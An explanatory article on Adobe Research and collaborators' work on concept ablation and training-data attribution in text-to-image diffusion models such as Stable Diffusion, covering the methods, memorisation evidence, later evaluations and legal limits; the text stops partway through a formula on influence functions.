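# Adobe Research's work on concept ablation and data attribution in text-to-image models

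## Before 2023: how text-to-image models learn from their training images

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the public web, many of them copyrighted. Since late 2022, researchers at Adobe Research, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley have worked on two ways to address the problems this creates. Concept ablation changes a trained model so that a prompt naming a style, a character or a particular picture no longer produces it. Data attribution finds the training images that most influenced a given output.

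Three papers started the work. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to teach a trained model a new subject efficiently. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to remove concepts from a model, and *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to identify the training images that influenced a generated image. Nupur Kumari, Sheng-Yu Wang and Jun-Yan Zhu worked at Carnegie Mellon, Richard Zhang and Eli Shechtman at Adobe Research, and Alexei Efros at Berkeley. Aaron Hertzmann, also of Adobe, shared his artwork for the customization paper and read a draft of the attribution paper. Kumari did some of the customization work as an Adobe intern, and Wang began the attribution work as one. All three papers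 acknowledge financial support from Adobe. For the attribution paper, this support was a gift, and the work also received a J.P. Morgan Chase Faculty Research Award.

Kumari and colleagues wrote in the ablation paper that "every creator should have the right to opt out" of large models, at any time and for any image. Wang and colleagues hoped that fair attribution would make it possible to reward people for supplying training data. In *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, a lecture on both projects, Zhu framed the complaint as the use of artists' work without consent or compensation. Zhu noted that opt-outs and payment are already standard on platforms for creative content. Generative models make both hard because the customer sees a new picture rather than anyone's file, and the influence of the training pictures is spread across the model's weights (the numbers that training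 adjusts).

### Training by predicting noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the training recipe these models follow in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The training program picks a picture from the training set and a random noise level, then mixes that much random noise into the picture. The network receives only the noisy picture and predicts the noise that was added. The program compares the prediction with the true noise, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

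In symbols, with $x$ for the training image and $\epsilon$ for the noise, the noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

and the diffusion loss for an image $x$ with caption $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \Phi(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

The step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, and Ho and colleagues used $T = 1{,}000$. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so that $x_t$ is almost the clean picture at the first step and almost pure noise at the last. $\Phi$ is the network, which receives the noisy image, the caption and the step, and returns its guess at $\epsilon$. The double bars with the square measure the squared distance between guess and truth. The weight $w_t$ lets some noise levels count for more than others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of noise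 and step. (Ho and colleagues write $\bar{\alpha}_t$ for what the Adobe and Carnegie Mellon papers call $\alpha_t$, and the ablation paper prints the norm without its square.)

The underlying theory prescribes a particular weight $w_t$, but Ho and colleagues got better pictures by setting it to 1 at every step, which puts more emphasis on the noisier, harder steps during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, this improved a common quality score from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better.

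To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

The loss can also be computed for a single picture, where it helps show whether a model trained on that picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They compared a picture's loss under models that had trained on it with its loss under models that had not. At a moderate noise level ($t = 100$), this comparison let them recognise 71% of a model's training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. So a single picture can leave a measurable trace, at least in a small model. They estimate that training even one large model costs millions of dollars, which makes the experiment hard to repeat at that scale.

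### How a caption steers the picture

Text enters the network through layers that perform cross-attention, an operation that lets each region of the picture draw on each word of the prompt. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built it into diffusion models in this form:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

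A text encoder turns each word or part of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers. The network multiplies these lists by a key matrix $W_K$ to get the keys $K$, and by a value matrix $W_V$ to get the values $V$. It multiplies its features for each region of the half-finished picture by a query matrix $W_Q$ to get the queries $Q$. The entry of $QK^{\top}$ for a region and a word is large when the region's query is similar to the word's key. The network divides these entries by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. A softmax then turns each region's entries into shares that add up to one, and the region receives the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

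Roughly, the key matrix $W_K$ determines where in the picture a word takes effect, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what it contributes there. Kumari and colleagues pointed out in the customization paper that text features enter the cross-attention block only through these two matrices. Developers can therefore change what "Grumpy Cat" produces, or teach the model a new word, by changing only $W_K$ and $W_V$.

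### Stable Diffusion and the data behind it

Rombach and colleagues also greatly reduced the computation that diffusion models need. The strongest models of the time worked directly on pixels, and training one could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Their latent diffusion model first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and adds and removes noise there. A decoder then turns the finished latent back into a full image. The loss stays the same, with the latent in place of the image.

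Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known descendant of this design, and the three papers above all use it. Its weights are public, so outsiders can edit them. Its training data are also public, which is necessary for tracing an output to a training image.

That data came from LAION, a community effort to build open datasets. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) released 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) released 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions. For the larger set, the compilers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies in case a picture fails to load. An automatic check then removed pairs whose text did not seem to fit the picture, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Each entry records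 the picture's web address and caption. The compilers strongly recommended using the set only for academic research. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version that most of the early studies examined, was trained first on more than 2 billion LAION images and then on 600 million that a filter had selected for visual appeal.

The automatic check relied on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that turn pictures and text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item. Similar items get similar lists, so a computer can find them quickly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each training round uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts the networks to move each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the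 other captions in the batch.

DINO, from Facebook AI Research, learns from images without captions. Caron, Touvron and colleagues call the training method self-distillation (*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, 2021). Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive differently altered versions of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's (*DinoTwins*, 2025). The resulting embedding changes little when a picture is cropped or recoloured.

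Both embeddings became standard tools for searching LAION for pictures that resemble an output, but they measure only resemblance. Wang and colleagues warned that judging visual similarity is not the same as attributing influence, and much of the later attribution work tries to measure influence itself.

### Evidence of copying

Text-to-image models sometimes copy their training images. In December 2022, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, ran 9,000 captions from a LAION subset of 12 million images through Stable Diffusion v1.4 and searched the subset for matches. They scored the matches with SSCD, an embedding built to detect copied images. About 170 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5, and among these the team saw a significant amount of copying, often of a background or an object rather than the whole image. No output matched the image whose caption had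 prompted it, but certain phrases tended to reproduce particular content. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, for example, produced one particular sofa about a fifth of the time.

The 1.88% figure is probably too low for such prompts, since the team searched only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data. The model also reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not among the pictures searched. However, captions taken from LAION may trigger copying more often than the prompts that ordinary users write.

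A month later Nasr and colleagues applied a much stricter test. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged the image as likely memorised and compared it with the original. They found 94 near-copies by pixel distance, and 109 when they included those they recognised by eye. One was a portrait of the author Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost unchanged when prompted with just her name. The "over a thousand" extracted images in the paper's abstract come mostly from small models that the team trained on CIFAR-10. Google's Imagen, a larger model with a smaller training set, produced copies at a higher rate than Stable Diffusion, with 23 from its 1,000 most-duplicated prompts.

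Duplication in the training set explains a good part of this, but not all of it. In the Somepalli study, the training pictures behind close matches appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture. But Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its data, and Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found copying even in newer systems whose makers had removed duplicates.

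Still, 109 out of 350,000 is about 0.03%, even among the pictures most likely to be reproduced. Almost no output has an identifiable original. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable likeness that was not close to any single training picture. Somepalli and colleagues saw something similar with about 20 painters, whose styles the model often kept even when it did not reproduce a known painting. Copy detection does little for artists imitated in this way, because it does not show how to stop the imitation or whose pictures made it possible.

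### Custom Diffusion

Both 2023 papers used a tool designed for customization, not for concept ablation or data attribution. Customization means fine-tuning, or further training, a finished model on one or a few pictures so that it can reproduce their subject or style. Kumari and colleagues designed the tool so that users could add their own dog or sofa to Stable Diffusion from as few as four photographs.

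Custom Diffusion is based on an experiment that fine-tuned the whole network on a new subject and measured how much each layer changed relative to its starting point. The cross-attention layers changed most, although they hold only 5% of the weights. The method therefore trains only these layers' key and value matrices, about 3% of the weights, plus the embedding of one new word, written V\*. The training caption for a pet would be "photo of a V\* dog", and the loss is the ordinary diffusion loss.

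Training on so few pictures also changes what the model generates for related words. A model trained on pictures of a "moongate" (a circular garden gate) starts generating gates when someone asks for a moon. To preserve the old meanings, the team added 200 real LAION pictures with captions similar to the new one. Without them, the measured difference between real pictures and the model's ordinary pictures of related things rose from 20.96 to 32.64.

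Custom Diffusion takes about 6 minutes per concept on two A100 graphics processors and needs 75 MB of storage, figures that Wang and colleagues repeat in the attribution paper. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes all of the diffusion network's weights, took about an hour on four of these processors and needed 3 GB. Human raters slightly preferred Custom Diffusion, choosing it over DreamBooth 53.5% of the time for fidelity to the prompt and 56.6% for likeness to the subject. Like the original model, it struggled to put a pet cat and a pet dog in one scene. Later work has kept its approach of quickly tuning a small set of weights, and *LatexBlend* (2025) still tunes the same two matrices and the same kind of new word.

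Custom Diffusion offered a small, well-understood part of the network where training links a name to its picture and where ablation might remove that link. It was also useful for attribution because, unlike ordinary training, it could produce a model known to have learned from one particular picture, and it took only 6 minutes.

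## From March 2023: removing a style, character or copied image from a trained model

Deleting the relevant pictures and retraining a model takes a lot of computing time and may not remove the unwanted content. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was retrained on LAION data with explicit images filtered out, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through the new model and still found 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. In March 2023, they and Kumari and colleagues each proposed editing the trained model instead.

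### How concept ablation works

In the ablation paper, Kumari and colleagues let the user choose what the model should draw in place of a removed concept. The user names an anchor concept that is broader than the removed one or similar to it. For Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous online for its frown, the anchor is "cat". After ablation, the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" should produce an ordinary cat, while related concepts, such as other cat breeds, should look the same as before.

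The team first tried reversing the training process. Ordinary training lowers the diffusion loss on a picture and its caption, so they raised the loss on pictures of the target, while penalizing large changes to the original weights. But a high loss only means that the network predicts the noise badly, which it can do in countless ways, and the outputs turned into noise with longer training. The model also got worse at drawing related concepts, probably because they depend on many of the same weights. Removing the Star Wars robot R2D2 this way changed pictures of BB8, another robot from the films, more than the team's final method did.

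That method trains the network to match a specific new output. The team used ChatGPT to write 200 captions containing "cat" and generated 1,000 pictures from them with Stable Diffusion itself. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. Each training example has a generated cat picture $x$, the anchor prompt $c$ ("photo of a cat") and the target prompt $c^*$ ("photo of a Grumpy Cat"). The method needs no pictures of Grumpy Cat and nothing from the original training set.

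The goal is for the edited network $\hat\Phi$ to produce the same range of pictures for $c^*$ as the original network $\Phi$ produces for $c$. The team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathcal{D}_{KL}\left(p_{\Phi}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\hat\Phi}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c^*)\right)$$

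Here $x_{0\ldots T}$ is the whole sequence of images from pure noise to the finished picture, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into a sum, which splits the comparison of the two networks into single denoising steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) of fixed width, and for two bell curves of equal width the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The centre depends only on the current noisy image, which is the same for both networks, and on the network's predicted noise. The image therefore cancels out, leaving the squared difference between two noise predictions, one for "cat" and one for "Grumpy Cat".

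Two shortcuts make this affordable. The team adds noise to the finished cat pictures instead of running the original model's full denoising process for every example. They also use the network under training for both predictions, on the assumption that its output for "cat" barely changes, which saves keeping a second large network in memory. The result is the model-based loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}(\hat\Phi(x_t,c,t)) - \hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

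The label sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the "cat" prediction as fixed and adjusts only the "Grumpy Cat" prediction.

The team also tried a simpler, noise-based loss. It pairs "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a picture of an ordinary cat and applies the usual diffusion loss to this deliberately wrong pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

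The model-based loss worked better than the noise-based loss. It needed about 100 training steps instead of 200, did as well or better on surrounding concepts, and gave visibly better results for Nemo and R2D2. A likely reason is that the added noise $\epsilon$ differs on every draw, while the network's own prediction for "cat" is a steadier target. In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) reproduced the experiments for Van Gogh and Grumpy Cat and also found the model-based loss better.

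"Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so editing one can disturb the other. For this target, the team added the ordinary diffusion loss on the cat pictures with their original captions.

### Results on 16 targets

Kumari and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with four characters, four artists and eight memorised images. They replaced Grumpy Cat with a cat, Snoopy with a dog, Nemo with a fish and R2D2 with a robot. They replaced the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski with painting in general. They judged success mainly by CLIP similarity between the outputs and the target's name, and reported that all eight characters and styles disappeared with little effect on surrounding concepts. But CLIP similarity is a rough measure because it compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, and Garg and Tiwari point out that no particular score marks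 a successful removal.

Memorised images were harder to remove, because paraphrases of the original caption often produced the same copy. The team kept generating paraphrases with ChatGPT until they had five that reproduced the image less than 30% of the time. They added the paraphrases most likely to trigger the copy to the target prompts, and deleted any copies from the 1,000 training pictures. After ablation, the share of samples that closely matched the memorised image (a score of at least 0.5 on SSCD, the copy-detection embedding) fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average. It fell from 100% to zero for a headline about the video game *The Long Dark*, and from 26.5% to zero for the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. The highest remaining rate was 1.5%, for a Van Gogh café scene. These rates are for the target prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the model responds to other wordings.

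To check general quality, the team generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions and calculated the FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). The FID rose from 16.35 for the original model to an average of 16.99 for the ablated ones.

Removing a concept takes about five minutes, according to the paper. Training took 3 minutes per 100 steps on two A6000 graphics processors, and characters and styles needed 100 to 200 steps. Most of the memorised images needed 800 steps, or about 24 minutes at the same rate. Making the training pictures adds much more time. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) lists 9,290 seconds of data preparation for ten concepts and 1,120 seconds of fine-tuning, figures taken from an earlier comparison on a single processor. Some of that preparation may be avoidable, since Kumari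 and colleagues found that 200 pictures worked almost as well as 1,000 for Grumpy Cat.

The method can also remove a combination of concepts while keeping the individual concepts. After the team ablated "kids with guns", that prompt produced images of children without guns, but the model could still generate children and guns separately.

### Choosing the weights and the anchor

The team compared tuning three sets of weights: the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which Custom Diffusion also tunes; the text embedding alone; and the entire diffusion network. Tuning only the embedding removed characters at least as well as tuning cross-attention, but a small spelling mistake in the name brought the character back. Tuning cross-attention was robust to such mistakes but slightly degraded surrounding concepts. For memorised images, tuning the entire network worked best.

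Kumari and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of anchor, but their evidence comes from one target, Grumpy Cat, for which "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" (the cat family) also worked. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied how erasing one concept affects others and concluded that a fixed, generic replacement is a poor choice. Their method, which selects a replacement for each target, preserved unrelated concepts better. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of anchor can also be abused, for example to make "Grumpy Cat" produce Garfield.

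### Erasing with only a name

Gandikota and colleagues do without an anchor. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept. It trains the edited network to match this target:

$$\hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t) \leftarrow \Phi(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\Phi(x_t,c^*,t) - \Phi(x_t,t)\right]$$

$\Phi(x_t,t)$ is the original network's prediction with no prompt, so the term in brackets is what the concept's name adds to the prediction. ESD subtracts that contribution, with a strength set by $\eta$. The prompt then pushes the picture away from the concept, but the user cannot choose what appears instead.

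The choice of weights also affects how widely ESD removes a concept. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers and mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing an artist's style. ESD-u tunes the other layers and removes the concept more widely. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also erased parts of that style from images in other artists' styles.

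They had people judge the style removal, which Kumari and colleagues did not do. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and images generated after ESD-x averaged 1.12. Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Erasing "church", for example, mainly removed the crosses. Across ten classes, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

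Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could circumvent their removal of a concept, even with the model's weights. Kumari and colleagues did not claim this about their own method, and later tests suggest that such removals can be circumvented.

### The stated limits and later tests

Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt only distantly related to a removed concept may still produce it. After they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the painting. They could fix this by ablating the title as well, or by averaging the loss over pictures of the target instead of the anchor. The second variant did slightly better on styles and slightly worse on characters.

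Garg and Tiwari's reproduction had more encouraging results with other titles. "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers" no longer produced Van Gogh's style, and a description of R2D2 that left out its name did not produce the robot. However, an indirect prompt still produced a memorised bitcoin picture. They also found that the method left brand logos partly visible. Tuning all the weights removed the Starbucks logo but may have weakened the model's ability to draw logos in general.

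Erasure can also be incomplete when the target is a broad category. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six other methods, including ESD, with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. After the methods erased a category such as "vehicle", members such as "car" still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Concept ablation usually replaces a narrow target with the category around it, so this result may matter less for removing Grumpy Cat than for removing all cartoon characters.

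The ablation paper also reports slight damage to neighbouring concepts, such as Monet's style after the removal of Van Gogh's. Later comparisons found much more damage. In figures that Upman and colleagues take from an earlier paper, ablating Van Gogh's style gave pictures in Monet's style an FID of 138.72, compared with 2.44 for their own method. This FID measures how much the pictures differ from the original model's, so it is not comparable with the 16.99 above. The same ablation hardly removed Van Gogh's style, whose CLIP score fell only from 29.21 to 28.80.

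*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Ablating Van Gogh's style changed pictures for ordinary captions less than ESD did (an FID of 8.11 against 13.60), but left more of the style. Concept ablation had almost no effect on five object classes, such as airplanes and birds. CLIP still recognised the target object in 97.7% of pictures, compared with 98.1% before ablation.

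These results are hard to reconcile with the successful removals in the original paper and the reproduction. Both 2026 teams were promoting rival methods and used concept ablation as a baseline, so they had less reason to tune it well. The choice of anchor is also less clear for a whole class like "airplane". But other methods damage neighbouring concepts too. In the Saha study, accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method and the measure, and the damage was greatest for the concepts closest to the target.

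The most serious limit is that anyone with the model's weights can retrain it to restore an ablated concept, as Kumari and colleagues state. They do not rule out recovery without the weights. Researchers have since recovered removed concepts in tests of several erasure methods.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing avoidance from destruction. An edit that works by avoidance steers the prompt elsewhere but leaves the model largely able to draw the concept, while one that works by destruction makes the model unlikely to draw it whatever the prompt. Lu and colleagues did not test concept ablation, but it looks more like avoidance, since it redirects a name to an anchor. They did test gradient ascent, which raises the diffusion loss on the target much as Kumari and colleagues' abandoned first attempt did. It was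 among the most thorough methods and also the most harmful to other concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 71.3% for ESD-x. The 2023 team had good reason to abandon it if they wanted to preserve neighbouring concepts, but doing so may have made their erasure less thorough.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, suggests that whether an erased concept can be recovered depends on its type. It examined 13 concepts and six methods, again not including this one, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Objects and nudity could often be recovered even when ordinary prompts no longer produced them. Most artists' styles and copyrighted characters showed only limited recovery. This is mildly good news for artists, although failing to recover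 a style does not prove it is gone.

### Removing many concepts at once

If every creator can opt out, a model will need thousands of removals. Kumari and colleagues removed four characters from one model and four artists from another by pooling the training examples and training for longer, while preserving surrounding concepts. At larger scales, the method damages other concepts too. Sun and colleagues successfully used it to remove celebrities, then checked whether a face detector still recognised 100 others. The score fell from 97.5% for the original model to 87.3% after ten removals, 32.3% after 50 and 11.1% after 100.

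Newer methods cope much better. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, place both 2023 methods among those that fine-tune the model. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates a picture. A further group, closed-form editing, keeps the idea of replacing one concept with another but calculates the new weights directly:

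$$\min_{W}\,\lVert W c^* - W_0\,c\rVert^2$$

Here $W_0$ is an original key or value matrix, and $c^*$ and $c$ are the text embeddings of the target concept and its replacement. The solution can be computed directly with linear algebra, without repeated training steps, and extra terms can be added to preserve other concepts.

Sun and colleagues restrict the edit to a rotation of the whole matrix, which preserves the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment, halving the weights barely affected pictures of a cat, while a slight rotation changed what the model drew. Their method removed 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, compared with 5,400 seconds for concept ablation, and kept recognition of the other celebrities at 94.4%.

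Researchers have also studied concept removal in models designed differently from Stable Diffusion. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) deals with removing several concepts from flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. *Obliviate* (2026) uses negative guidance on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece. Stronger guidance generally removes more of the target but can make the pictures worse, a familiar trade-off.

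### Suppression and removal

All of these methods change what a model produces, but none takes an artist's pictures out of its training. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call the first "suppression" and the second "removal", and argue that neither guarantees the other. A suppressed picture may still affect the weights and other outputs. Removal normally means training a new model without the chosen data, and even that may not stop the unwanted output. Their example is CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

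If a statute required a developer to delete particular training data, Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not be enough. It also may not help when the complaint is that someone used personal data without consent. It might be enough in other cases. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Concept ablation can, on request, stop a model from imitating an artist, but the artist's pictures have still helped to train it, so ablation offers less than the right to opt out that Kumari and colleagues want for creators.

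US copyright law also makes suppression difficult. Courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and they have no formula for deciding this. A method that blocks one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss another, and a broader method may also block lawful parody.

Retraining a model without the artist's work may not provide better evidence in court. If the retrained model still produces the same picture, a developer could argue that the work did not cause it. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or derivative works may remain in the training data. They are also wary of treating a different picture as proof of the work's influence, since two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt.

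## 2023 and 2024: finding the training images behind a generated image

The most direct way to find out whether an artist's pictures mattered is to retrain the model without them, though the result may be weak evidence in court. Retraining is impractical as a way to search for influential pictures, because a training set of $N$ images has $2^N$ possible subsets and retraining a large model even once is very expensive. Nobody therefore knows which training images truly influenced an output of Stable Diffusion, which makes it hard to tell a good attribution method from one that only finds similar-looking images.

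In 2023 the team gave models a known influence and checked whether attribution methods could find it. In 2024 they retrained a smaller model without the training images a method had picked and checked how well it could still produce the generated image.

### A benchmark with a known influence

For the 2023 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used Custom Diffusion to customize Stable Diffusion on an exemplar, then generated new pictures with the resulting model. Since the exemplar is known to have influenced these pictures, a good attribution method should rank it above random images from LAION.

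The team made 6,930 models of objects, each from a single photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They made another 11,362 models of artistic styles, each from an average of about seven pictures taken from the portfolio site Behance or from Artchive, a website of works by well-known painters. In total, over 18,000 models produced over 4 million images. Some prompts put the object in a new scene, and others changed its medium, for example to a watercolour or a tattoo. The team left out object classes that Custom Diffusion reproduced badly, so the benchmark is probably easier than attributing arbitrary pictures.

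The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. The images from Stable Diffusion's original training still influence every output, so a method that ranks one of them first may be correct but marked wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this as label noise and consider the benchmark useful in aggregate.

To test an embedding, the team mixed the exemplars with a million random LAION images and ranked them all by similarity to the output. They measured recall in the top ten, the share of exemplars that ranked among the ten most similar images. Random guessing would score about 0.00001. Existing embeddings scored 0.19 to 0.55 on objects, where DINO did best, but only 0.17 to 0.23 on styles. DINO had an advantage on objects because it had itself learned from ImageNet photographs. ALADIN, an embedding built to describe style, did worse than DINO and CLIP even on styles.

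Changing the medium made objects much harder to trace. DINO's recall on held-out object classes was 0.85 with ordinary scenes and 0.57 with other media. This is partly because the right answer becomes unclear. A charcoal drawing of a bird could reasonably be traced to charcoal drawings or to photographs of birds.

### Tuning the embeddings

The benchmark also supplied training data for better embeddings. The team used contrastive learning, the method that also trained CLIP, with pairs made of an exemplar and a picture from the model customized on it:

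$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(t_i^{\top}s_i/\nu)}{\sum_j \exp(t_i^{\top}s_j/\nu)} - \log\frac{\exp(t_i^{\top}s_i/\nu)}{\sum_j \exp(t_j^{\top}s_i/\nu)}$$

The embedding of exemplar $i$ is $t_i$, the embedding of its generated picture is $s_i$, and their dot product $t_i^{\top}s_i$ measures similarity. The constant $\nu$, set to 1, controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The first term falls when the exemplar is closer to its own generated picture than to those of other exemplars, and the second falls when the generated picture is closer to its own exemplar than to other exemplars.

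The team left the original encoder unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, with a penalty that kept this layer close to a rotation. On painters from Artchive, who were not in the training data, CLIP's recall rose from 0.23 to 0.32 with the penalty and fell to 0.08 without it. For new object classes in other media, CLIP improved from 0.29 to 0.45 and DINO from 0.57 to 0.63.

A control experiment casts doubt on how much of this improvement reflects better detection of influence. The team captioned real pictures automatically, generated images from those captions with the ordinary Stable Diffusion, and tuned the embeddings on the resulting pairs. Although the model had not been customized on the real pictures, CLIP's recall rose from 0.271 to 0.359, almost as much as with customized pairs (0.363). DINO's recall rose from 0.376 to 0.393 with the control pairs and to 0.406 with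 the customized pairs. Most of CLIP's gain seems to come from learning to match real pictures with generated ones of the same content.

### From similarity to a percentage

The team then converted similarities into percentage scores:

$$\hat P(x\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\text{ReLU}\left(e^{(s-s_{0})/\tau}-\lambda\right)}{\sum_j \text{ReLU}\left(e^{(s_j-s_{0})/\tau}-\lambda\right)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the training image $x$ and the output $\tilde x$, and $s_0$ is the highest similarity of any training image. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls as similarity drops. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so images below the threshold $\lambda$ score zero, and the division makes the scores add up to 100%. The team fitted $\tau$ and $\lambda$ on the benchmark, where the correct scores are equal for all exemplars and zero for every other image. Without this fitting,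 the scores were nearly the same for every training image.

The team also scored ordinary Stable Diffusion outputs against all of LAION-400M. For an output resembling *The Last Supper*, for example, the method retrieved other paintings of that scene. But the percentages estimate how likely an image is to be the exemplar of a customized model, and an ordinary output has no exemplar. Using them to divide payments among artists would require much stronger evidence.

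### Why the benchmark says less about ordinary training

To test whether the benchmark predicts success on the general problem, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several captions each. They used one caption per image for training and the others as prompts. Embeddings that did well on the benchmark generally did well here too with 10 or 100 images, but the link was weaker with 1,000.

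This is likely because the test counts all 1,000 pictures as correct answers for every output. Most of them may have had very little influence on a generated skier, and LAION contains many pictures that look more like the skier. Each picture's influence also shrinks as the set grows. Ordinary training uses billions of images, which shrinks it far more, so a good score on the benchmark is only weak evidence that a method can attribute ordinary outputs.

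### Influence as the effect of removal

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of influence that does not depend on customization. A set of training images has counterfactual influence on an output if a model retrained from scratch without those images can no longer reproduce the output. Testing one set takes one retraining, but finding the most influential set would take an impossible number of retrainings, so a practical method has to estimate each image's influence.

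The classical estimate is the influence function, from statistics. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, derive it by asking what would happen if one training example counted slightly less. They approximate how the best weights would shift, then how that shift would change the loss on the output. Up to a constant, the score is

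$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

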